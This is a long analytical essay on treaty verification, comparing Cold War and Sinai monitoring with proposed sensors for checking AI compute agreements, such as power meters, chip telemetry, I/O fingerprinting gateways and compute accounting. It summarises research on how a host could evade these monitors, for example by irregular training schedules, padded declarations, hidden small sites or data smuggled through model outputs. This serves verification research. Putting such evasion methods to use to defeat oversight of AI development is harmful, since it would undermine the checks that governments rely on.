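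The permanent post at Votkinsk needed few people. Trembley (1990), in *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites*, counted five military officers and about 23 contractors there. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, quotes Phyllis Sanders, a nurse on the team, who recalled that every inspector, whatever their main job, sat several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building, watching the traffic.

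Most of the equipment was simple. It included cameras, traffic lights, barriers, loops in the road that registered passing vehicles, and infrared profilers. Inspectors had it working by June 1989, and before that they relied mainly on their eyes and tape measures. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the plant's gates each week, but only cargo at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II missile (3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across) had to go through the Soviet inspection area. The inspectors therefore saw every departing vehicle but examined few closely.

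For the 20 months before CargoScan started work, the Americans' best chance of finding an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister was their right to look inside eight canisters a year, which they could pick at random. If five of the 40 missiles leaving in a year had been SS-20s, eight random picks would have had a 69% chance of finding at least one. Without the permanent post, inspectors could not have chosen from every missile that left.

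According to Trembley, the monitoring system cost about $12.4 million, excluding research and development, and installing and running it for the first year cost more than $10 million. The full cost is uncertain. *Arms Control* (1991), by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that agencies did not always account for treaty costs separately.

Harahan's account of the first three years reports no discovery of a banned missile, and the only serious incident it describes at the gates is the CargoScan dispute. The record would look the same if the host was honest, if the inspectors had deterred it from cheating, or if it was building banned missiles at another factory. Nobody can calculate a detection probability from this record, because there is no known attempt to get a banned missile past the inspectors.

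### Ground sensors in the Sinai

Better figures on false alarms come from the Sinai. After the 1973 war, Israel held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for tanks across the peninsula. In September 1975 it agreed to withdraw from them in return for American monitoring. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998), a history published by Sandia National Laboratories, describes the civilian American mission that watched the approaches to the passes from February 1976 to January 1980. The mission worked alongside UN peacekeepers, who patrolled the buffer zone and inspected the troops on either side.

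The mission used 200 to 300 unattended ground sensors, devices that signal when something moves nearby. Most were seismic and could detect a vehicle up to 500 metres away and a person up to 50. Technicians set them in rows of three leading away from the road. A heavy vehicle triggered the farther sensors as well as the nearest, so operators could estimate its weight. Observers at watch stations then used binoculars and night-vision scopes to see what had triggered the sensors. They could report a violation to both governments within five minutes.

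The sensors went off about 200 times a day, nearly always because of permitted traffic or natural causes. Gazelles, camels and sonic booms triggered them. Over almost four years this adds up to roughly 287,000 activations. The mission reported 90 violations, or about one for every 3,200 activations. The ratio is approximate because 19 of the violations involved unidentified aircraft, which observers may have spotted without the sensors. Vannoni describes all 90 as relatively minor.

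The mission could tolerate this alarm rate because it had staff in its watch stations. In 1977 MITRE, an American research corporation, studied whether the mission could close the stations and send a patrol after each alarm instead. That would have needed more staff and money, because about 6,000 vehicles a month entered the sensor fields and operators had to quickly tell authorised traffic from the rest.

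The host states' secrets were fairly safe. The sensors were old, unclassified models that anyone could buy, and they broadcast without encryption. The mission destroyed its paper records after 30 days unless an incident was still open. That rule left little accumulated data to reanalyse later, though it would also have hindered an inspector looking for a slow pattern.

General Ensio Siilasvuo, who commanded the UN force, thought the American system added very little security and called its equipment old-fashioned. Vannoni argues that simplicity helped, because both armies could understand the sensors, and more advanced ones would have raised suspicions of spying. A 1977 audit by the US General Accounting Office gives Siilasvuo some support, since it concluded that the American presence mattered more than the surveillance. The sensors' detection rate is unknown. Operators told stories of both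 sides deliberately testing the system, but Vannoni gives no count of the intrusions the system missed.

In a 1995 survey by European researchers, 90% of the 114 peacekeepers and defence officials who replied thought unattended ground sensors useful in principle, though only 27% had used any (Dorn 2011, *Unattended ground sensors*). Most would accept one false alarm a day but not five. This is a demanding standard for persistent monitoring, because 200 sensors that each took a reading every minute would take 288,000 readings a day and could raise only one false alarm among them. Mobility Engineering's *Target Detection and Classification Using Seismic and PIR Sensors* still lists high false alarm rates as a common limit on these devices, because their software can't always distinguish one kind of target from another.

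### Daily pictures from orbit

Satellite operators also have to choose between frequent and sharp pictures. VCDNP (2016), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reported that new companies were launching many small, cheap satellites with resolutions of 0.8 to 5 metres, while larger satellites could do better than 0.5 metres. The small ones return to the same place more often. Planet Labs' fleet of small satellites photographs all the world's land every day at about 3.7 metres, according to the Middle East Forum's *The Glass Battlefield*. Moric (2022) surveyed 300 optical and radar systems in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*. According to ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, the survey found that commercial satellites could together observe a place in the northern hemisphere at 5-metre resolution every six hours on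 average with cameras and every two hours with radar.

Suppose a host parks banned launchers in the open for ten days. A high-resolution satellite that passes once a month and recognises them 90% of the time has a 30% chance of catching them. A low-resolution satellite that passes every day, with a 20% chance of noticing a change each time, has an 89% chance if the passes are independent. Clouds can hide a site for several days in a row, so the figure for a camera would be lower. The low-resolution image also shows only that something large has arrived. If lawful trucks are common there, an inspector needs a high-resolution image to know whether to protest.

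Even a series of good images can show activity at a site without revealing its purpose. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* used commercial images to follow work at a nuclear test site. The images showed a new horizontal tunnel and vertical drilling, but the purpose of the work remained unclear. More frequent images of the tunnel entrance would not have shown what was inside.

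The choice between frequent and sharp pictures may be disappearing. BlackSky (2025), a satellite company, advertises 35-centimetre images with less than 90 minutes between passes. But sharp images of many sites every day can still be extremely expensive, according to *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024). If the price falls, hosts will lose the protection they had when sharp pictures were rare. They can't negotiate limits with every satellite company, so they will have to rely on roofs to hide sensitive activity.

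### Leaving Votkinsk

In 2009, as START was about to expire, American inspectors were still monitoring the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant, by then under that treaty. Russia wanted them out. *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (RIA Novosti, 2009) cited a source close to the talks who said that Russian inspectors had not watched an American plant since 2001. The United States wanted to stay because the factory made all of Russia's intercontinental missiles. Republicans warned that leaving would cripple efforts to police Russian compliance, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The inspectors left on 4 December.

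The replacement treaty, New START, relied on notices and spot checks instead. Russia had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, and every missile had a serial number that inspectors visiting a base could check against a list. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service objected that the United States would have no independent count of new missiles. Inspectors also could not be sure that each serial number was unique, because Russia supplied them.

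American officials answered that after 15 years of counting, they already knew roughly how many missiles Russia had. Production had also fallen from dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s to six or seven, so about 30 people were monitoring a gate that a new missile passed through every eight weeks or so. Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On* judged that Washington seemed to care more about data from missile test flights.

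The officials had the better case for 2009, though the critics' argument would have been stronger in 1988. A gate watch is justified when violations are brief and must pass a known point, when inspectors need a complete count, or when the host could wait for visitors to leave. By 2009 the inspectors had their count, and an illegal missile would have had to stay somewhere for years, where a random visit might find it. Monitoring in the Sinai changed in a similar way. Once Egypt and Israel had made peace, the Americans switched off the sensors, and the inspectors who came later relied on staffed observation posts, regular inspections and survey flights.

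Rare but deep inspection is better when a coarse sensor can't record the evidence, such as the contents of a building photographed only from above, or when the host needs to keep its routine secret. But inspectors still need a way to choose which buildings to enter. In the Sinai, the UN's inspections improved after it began receiving the results of American survey flights.

Occasional inspections also require the host to grant access each time. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking New START by refusing inspections, and in February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose verifying nuclear arms control through "cooperative technical means" instead of visits.

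## What sensors in an AI data center detect and reveal

AI data centers run day and night, so an inspector checking an agreement on AI compute would want sensors that record continuously. The inspector would use them to look for three violations by the host: training a model without declaring it, using part of its capacity for other undeclared work, and declaring one job but running another.

Sensors close to the chips can detect more treaty violations than sensors at the edge of the site, but their raw readings also reveal more sensitive information.

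| Where the sensor sits | What it measures | Violation it could show | What raw readings could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power supply, or a heat camera outside | Total electricity use, waste heat | Undeclared training, if readings are frequent enough | How busy the site is, and when |
| Power supply of a server or chip | Electricity use of one machine | Undeclared training, undeclared use of capacity | The model's structure, perhaps its weights |
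| Cables leaving the site | Traffic in and out | False declarations, results of undeclared work | Users' questions and the model's answers |
| Cables between servers | Part of the data that chips exchange | Undeclared training, false declarations | Parts of the model, its data and its code |
| Connections between chips | Most of the data that chips exchange | All three | Weights, data and code |
| Inside the chip | The programs and data it runs | All three | Everything above |

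### Power and heat for a whole site

An inspector can learn some things about a data center without entering the building. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that infrared images could reveal a hidden data center, because its heat is hard to mask. They also suggest estimating a site's computing from its total energy use, though the estimate may be good enough to catch only large violations. A competitor who saw hourly energy figures would learn when the site's customers are busiest and how fast the business is growing.

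A power meter that takes several readings a second can also pick up the rhythm of training. During training, thousands of chips process a batch of examples together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power drops by about 30% during each exchange, so the whole site's electricity use pulses. Chips that answer users' questions don't pause together in this way.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the site's electricity supply could find this pulse. It used simulated data because companies do not share whole-facility measurements. A program searched five-minute stretches of readings for a steady rhythm, and could follow one that drifted as chips slowed down or heated up. At a 1% false alarm rate, the program's success depended heavily on the meter.

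| Readings per second | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | At least 96% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | No better than chance |

Averaging has the same effect. A meter that takes 20 readings a second but averages each over a full second detects only 32% of runs, because the average smooths out a cycle that lasts about a second. Meters with similar specifications can therefore differ greatly in what they detect.

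Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knew the detector and tried eight kinds of disguise. Only very irregular training schedules worked well. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of monitoring still caught 87% of such runs, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per run. Irregular schedules also make learning less efficient. In a test with a small model on a real chip, the operator needed 93% more compute to get the same result, though the penalty might differ for a model thousands of times larger.

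The meter detects a rhythm in power use, whatever the cause, so other machinery with a regular cycle can raise an alarm, and so can some lawful AI work, such as processing large batches of stored documents. Equipment that smooths a site's power use would hide the pulse, and an operator might install it just to protect the electricity grid. The inspector would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

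The pulse also reveals some information about the model, because the pulse's speed depends on the model's size, the number of examples in a batch, the type of chip and how the chips are connected. An analyst couldn't work out all of these from the speed alone, but one who already knew the chips and how they were connected could narrow down the model's size and the batch size.

### Power at each server and chip

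In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expected it would be hard to tell jobs apart by power use if a determined state was trying to hide them. Experiments in 2026 gave better results than they expected, but on at most eight chips at a time.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a program to sort the recordings into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The program was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, so an inspector would not need to know which model the host was using.

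*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a program that learned only what the declared work looked like, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything that didn't match. When an H200 GPU alternated between declared work and hidden training, the program caught all 188 episodes of training, usually within about three seconds. An inspector can use this method without guessing in advance how the host might cheat.

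In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors already built into Nvidia chips. Their program read nine quantities, including power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip.

| Experiment | Sensor | Readings per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings | 1 | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms |
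| Kimpson | Probe on the power cable | 200,000 | All 188 episodes caught, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cable | 10 million | 97% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, keeping 1 reading in 256 | Same recordings | About 39,000 | Almost unchanged |

One reading a second was enough for the built-in sensors but not for the simulated site meter. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the built-in sensors measured nine quantities for each chip, while the site meter measured one total for the whole building.

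All three methods did worse on cases that differed from the examples they had learned from. Rahman and Tajdari's program caught only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, each of which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested a program on each disguise after it had learned only the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for one brief step in training raised that figure to at least 98%.

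Kimpson's method depends on the sample of declared work that the inspector records at the start. When the sample left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so the inspector would know something was wrong. If the host ran training while the inspector recorded the sample, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on a known example of training exposes some of these failures, but not all.

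If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, together they would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could ignore alarms from scattered chips, since a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once, but nobody has tested that rule on a real cluster.

The host also controls the software that reports readings from built-in sensors, so it could falsify the readings unless the chip prevents this. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and guard it against tampering.

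### Compute accounting

Recognising training doesn't help an inspector who wants to rule out undeclared work of every kind. For that, the inspector has to show that the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing the site has done. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this with power meters and similar sensors. The simplest has five steps:

1. The host declares every large job, including its code, data and results. The declaration goes to a computer cluster that both sides have secured, so the inspector can test the material but not take it away.
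2. The inspector re-runs randomly chosen parts of the jobs on that cluster, to check that they produce the declared results.
3. The inspector measures how long the host's chips were running, for example with a power meter on each server.
4. The inspector calculates how much chip time the declared jobs needed.
5. The inspector subtracts the fourth figure from the third. Whatever remains is chip time that the host has not explained.

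The fourth step uses this formula:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (operations per hour at top speed × share of top speed achieved)

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the inspector assumes the declared jobs ran at 50% of top speed, which is common in training. If the host declares 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, the jobs needed 6 million chip-hours. That leaves 1.2 million chip-hours unexplained, enough to keep almost 1,700 chips busy for the whole month.

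But if the host's jobs ran at only 42% of top speed, those jobs account for all 7.2 million chip-hours and the host has hidden nothing. According to Baker and colleagues, jobs can run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of top speed, depending on the job, the chips and the quality of the software. If the inspector assumes a high figure, an honest but inefficient host looks guilty, while a low figure leaves an efficient cheat room to hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping hosts reach the assumed efficiency, although that would mean giving technical help to a rival.

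The inspector can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, which avoids guessing how fast the jobs ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work this method could miss, even with a perfect meter. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies, and the host controls much of the variation. If the declared work could plausibly have used more energy than it did, the host can spend the difference on something else. Leaving out cooling and other overheads, the energy limit on hidden work is:

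hidden work = declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The formula measures declared and hidden work as shares of the site's capacity. Suppose declared jobs fill half the capacity and each of their operations uses 1 to 1.4 units of energy, while a hidden operation uses at least 0.8. The host could then hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 25% of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared jobs leave free.

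Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a host could hide work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because a chip does more operations per second with less precise numbers, which the hidden work could use. This worst case assumes that every range takes the value most favorable to the host at the same time, which may not be possible in practice, but one schedule they constructed did hide at least 41%.

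Extra checks, such as re-running the declared jobs under the conditions the inspector observed, brought the figure down to 5.9% at best, equivalent to the work of 590 chips on a 10,000-chip site. Each check requires the host to disclose more about its jobs, so the meter is more intrusive than it appears if the inspector needs that information to interpret its readings.

A third option is to match each hour of a chip's activity to the power pattern the declared job should produce. Kimpson's experiment on one chip is an early test of this.

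### A gateway that records fingerprints

A host that trains a model in secret usually needs to get the results out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device passes traffic through, but first overwrites unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, since the host could hide messages in either.
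2. It calculates a hash, or short code, from the contents and sends the inspector only the hashes.
3. The host keeps a copy of the original traffic.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The host sends the matching originals to a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and re-runs the declared jobs to see whether they produce the same output.

Random checks need not cover much of the traffic. If the host misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The inspector never reads users' questions or the model's answers, and even the secure facility receives only the records the inspector picks.

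As with the information barriers for warheads, each side might worry that the other had tampered with the electronics, so the proposal avoids any processor that both sides have to trust. Optical splitters, which have no electronics, send a copy of the light signal in one fibre down another. The host can use its copy to check that only correct hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can use the same method to check the parts of the device that the host controls. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use them to smuggle out information.

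Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, though they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device works only if no other connection leaves the building, which someone would have to verify by physical inspection.

The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's own answers. When the secure facility re-runs a job, the answers can differ slightly for innocent reasons, so the check has to allow small differences, and a host could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could send out 40 million bits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and they cite recent work suggesting that this is practical.

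The gateway also can't detect work whose results stay inside the data center or are very small. For example, an undeclared experiment with a yes-or-no result would need almost no traffic.

### Taps between servers and between chips

Taps inside the building could catch some of the work that the gateway misses, because they copy the data that chips exchange during a job. Baker and colleagues compare taps on connections between servers, which carry about 100 gigabytes a second, with taps on connections between individual chips, which carry terabytes a second. Storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so taps would have to keep random samples or analyse the data on the spot.

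Taps are easier to install between servers than inside them. The cables and switches between servers follow more open standards, and technicians can replace them. Chips in the same server often communicate over proprietary links, and their memory sits in the same package as the processor, so tapping those connections would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware.

A tap between servers also poses less risk to the host, because traffic among the chips inside a server never reaches it, but this also limits what the inspector can detect. Undeclared work that fits inside a single server would leave little trace on the cables outside, and even a large training run would be only partly visible. Baker and colleagues think these taps may be more useful for supporting the re-running of declared jobs than as a guarantee on their own.

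Nobody yet has a complete method for proving, from the data copied by taps at either place, that a cluster ran only the declared program. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the host also has to share the keys or turn off the encryption, which could weaken its protection against theft. The proposed remedy is to analyse the samples only on computers that both sides have secured, and to release little more than a verdict.

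Scher and Thiergart discuss capping how much data may flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, which would give inspectors some of the benefit of reading the data without reading it. The cap would leave enough capacity for text answers to users but far too little for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the host's code. The cap would not stop a group from running smaller undeclared jobs by itself.

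### Logs inside the chip

The chip itself would be the most detailed sensor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity, which would directly support compute accounting. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which result. The inspector could then check a declaration against the record instead of inferring the job from its power use. A secure count of certificates would show whether the host had deleted any.

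These logs could expose the host's weights, data and code, so the host would need strong protection. With confidential computing, chips can already run a program that both sides have approved, using data that neither side can read, and report only the outcome. This acts like an information barrier inside the chip.

Security is this technology's weak point. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology. A new vulnerability could let a host fake the log or an inspector steal the model. An inspector might also distrust a chip made by the host's country. Engineers often can't fix security flaws in a chip after it is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors are easier to replace, which is a reason to accept their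 lower precision.

### What the same signals give away

Spies can use the same physical traces as inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp list studies that recovered the structure and weights of AI models from the signals that chips give off. In 2022 Maia and colleagues showed that the magnetic field around a chip's power cable reveals the structure of the neural network running on the chip. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp propose senses the same field, so it carries a similar risk.

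Other studies have reconstructed the text that users exchange with a model. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to only a few of the model's specialised parts. The pattern of active parts depends on the text, so an observer who can see the pattern can infer the text from it. Kulp also co-authored one of these studies, the 2026 paper "Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text". A site's power meter doesn't show which parts are active, so the risk is greater with taps and with sensors close to the chip.

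Rahman and Tajdari describe their built-in readings as privacy-preserving because the program never touches weights, data or code. That is true, but someone might still infer private information from the readings. Kimpson and colleagues' paper on hidden compute cites studies in which one program on a shared machine used power and energy counters to recover the structure of a model that another program was running. Those counters may have given more detail than Rahman and Tajdari's monitor, which takes one reading a second, so the studies don't show that it leaks as much.

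Keeping fewer readings might protect the host's secrets with little loss of detection confidence. Gargiulo and Kulp could discard 255 of every 256 readings and still recognise training almost as well. A slower probe would protect the host well if most of the secrets are in the discarded detail, but very little if they are in the slower changes that remain.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how well the probe recognised training at different sampling rates, but not how much the recordings revealed about a model's design, weights or users at each rate. The evidence of leakage they cite comes from separate experiments. Negotiators would need both measurements from the same sensor to plot detection against leakage. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings and Kimpson has published his, so another team could try to extract the models' secrets from the same data that the detectors used.

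## Setting sensor limits in an AI compute treaty

No treaty in force in early December 2026 limits what a sensor may record in an AI data center, because none restricts AI computing. A few domestic rules count operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on the developers' own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up an independent technical way to check that those figures are accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run.

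### What would need checking

Britain has the broadest plan. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. None of these guardrails caps computing or mentions sensors. Checking them would mostly mean giving experts access to a company's models and records. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this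 agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the agreement needs the United States and China on board.

The United States and China have started with something smaller than a compute treaty. The May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi led to talks on AI safety, though Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could derail them. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. His offer left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). An alert system can work without sensors if each government reports its own incidents, but neither would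 know what the other had not reported.

On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the most advanced AI development, which means controlling how fast capabilities grow. Pacing is hard to check because no sensor measures capability, so a deal would have to rest on claims about activities that leave a physical trace. Amodo gives three examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that certain chips are used only to answer users, that the model they run is one that passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses the agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the demand for it.

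The largest political doubt is whether China would consent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises, in its full title, against counting them out.

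### A procedure for setting the limit

Whatever claim the parties agreed to check, they would still have to decide how much a sensor may record. The experience of earlier treaties suggests settling it in this order:

1. Name the significant violation, as an amount of computing in a stated time.
2. Divide that amount by the computing that the monitored sites deliver in the same time. The result is the largest error the inspector can tolerate.
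3. Choose the coarsest sensor, or combination of sensors, whose measured error is smaller than that, at a false alarm rate both sides accept.
4. Cap how often the sensor takes a reading and how much data may leave the site.
5. Test the sensor jointly, for leakage as well as detection, before installing it.
6. Agree in advance which readings entitle the inspector to a sharper look, and how sharp.
7. Set a date on which the figures expire or change.

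The order matters because setting the number first protects the host from a requirement that becomes stricter as the equipment improves, as critics said the American requirement did with the CORRTEX cable.

The worked example below uses a case that Daley describes as deliberately demanding. The United States and China agree not to carry out any training run above a set number of operations without declaring it in advance.

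### A site with 100,000 chips

Suppose one monitored site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. If the host's jobs average 35% of top speed, the site delivers:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations a year

Inspectors who account for this total with a 5% error could miss about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ with a 1% error. All these figures rise in proportion to chip speed.

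Whether that is too much depends on the treaty's threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from four treaty proposals. Two, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would ban training above 10²⁷ operations and require a licence above 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10²⁵. The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its draft, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring from 10²².

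| Threshold in operations | Where it appears | Secret runs that fit in a 5% error | Secret runs that fit in a 1% error | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two proposals | 0.06 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 10²⁶ | US reporting rule, 2023 to 2025 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, ban in one proposal, licence in two | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in MIRI's draft | 55 | 11 | 0.09% |
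| 10²² | Monitoring in MIRI's draft | 5,500 | 1,100 | 0.0009% |

A 5% error is small enough for a threshold of 10²⁶ but far too large for one of 10²⁵, where even a 1% error is slightly too large.

In Kimpson and colleagues' best result for accounting with power meters, a host could hide 5.9% of capacity. If that figure carries over to this site, the method meets the requirement at 10²⁶ but misses it at 10²⁵ by a factor of more than six. Without their extra checks, a host could hide at least 41% of capacity, so the method would meet neither requirement.

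The host's declarations add error even if the meter is accurate. Baker and colleagues describe how a host could hide work by inflating the jobs it declares. It could claim to have run the same job twice, submit code full of calculations that its chips never performed, or declare a job whose answers a method using less compute could have predicted. Inspectors can search for duplicates and check the intermediate steps of a calculation, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest to catch. To look for it, inspectors would have to analyse the host's code, at least inside a computer that both sides have secured.

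### Sites that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater would target the part of the system that is easiest to evade. A very accurate meter at a declared site may therefore do little to improve detection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large cooling towers or chillers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

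At the same 35% use, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations a year, as much as a 10% accounting error could hide at the declared site. A hidden site of 1,000 chips would match a 1% error. If a building with 5,000 chips could go unnoticed, demanding accounting to within 1% at the declared site would make an honest host expose more of its work, while a dishonest host could still run its computation at the hidden site.

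Tracking the chips themselves would help more, and a list of their locations would reveal less about a model than its power readings do. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so new ones are fairly easy to follow. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million are untraceable, though intelligence agencies might reduce that number. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents and rated hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because no central body has the power to demand them. A public database of open sources, which needs nobody's consent, was rated highly feasible.

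### Cheaper training and scattered work

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If 10²⁶ operations is today's dangerous amount, about a third of that will be enough next year, and the tolerable error shrinks at the same pace. The tolerable error also shrinks if the host can divide one training run among several sites, because the host can then exploit the margin of error at each one. The table assumes ten sites of 100,000 chips and no loss of efficiency from splitting the work.

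| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | Tolerable error, one site | Tolerable error, ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% | 0.03% |

A method with a 5.9% error that is adequate on the day of signing would become inadequate at a single site in less than five months. A method with a 1% error would remain adequate for two years. If the site also grew as fast as the world's largest site has been growing, doubling every seven months, that period would fall to less than a year.

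Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention of that size would use up most of the two years at once. MIRI would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as computing. This would slow the fall in operations needed, but it would bring inspectors much closer to what companies most want to keep secret.

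Work spread across several sites is easier to deal with because the sites depend on each other's data. Ten sites training one model have to exchange data constantly, so a treaty could cap the traffic between them or require it to pass through a gateway that checks it. Either measure would probably reveal less of the host's secret information than meters ten times as accurate at every site.

### Capping the readings and the data

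Compute accounting has to be precise because it is meant to detect any undeclared work. A sensor meant to detect only large training runs can be much coarser. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated site meter needed two readings a second, so that rate is the natural cap for a rule aimed only at large runs on one site. The treaty would also have to specify the period over which each reading may be averaged.

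At that rate a meter takes about 63 million readings a year. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they fill about 126 megabytes, roughly one eight-thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte model, so a year of readings could not contain the model even if every reading carried a piece of the weights. Unlike a cap on precision, a cap on total data limits how much information any future software can extract from the readings. It protects large secrets much better than small ones, though, because a new training method might fit on a page.

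The parties could go further and keep the readings in a sealed box on site that sends out only a yes or no each day. This would limit the output to 365 bits a year, but the parties would again face the problem of trusting an information barrier.

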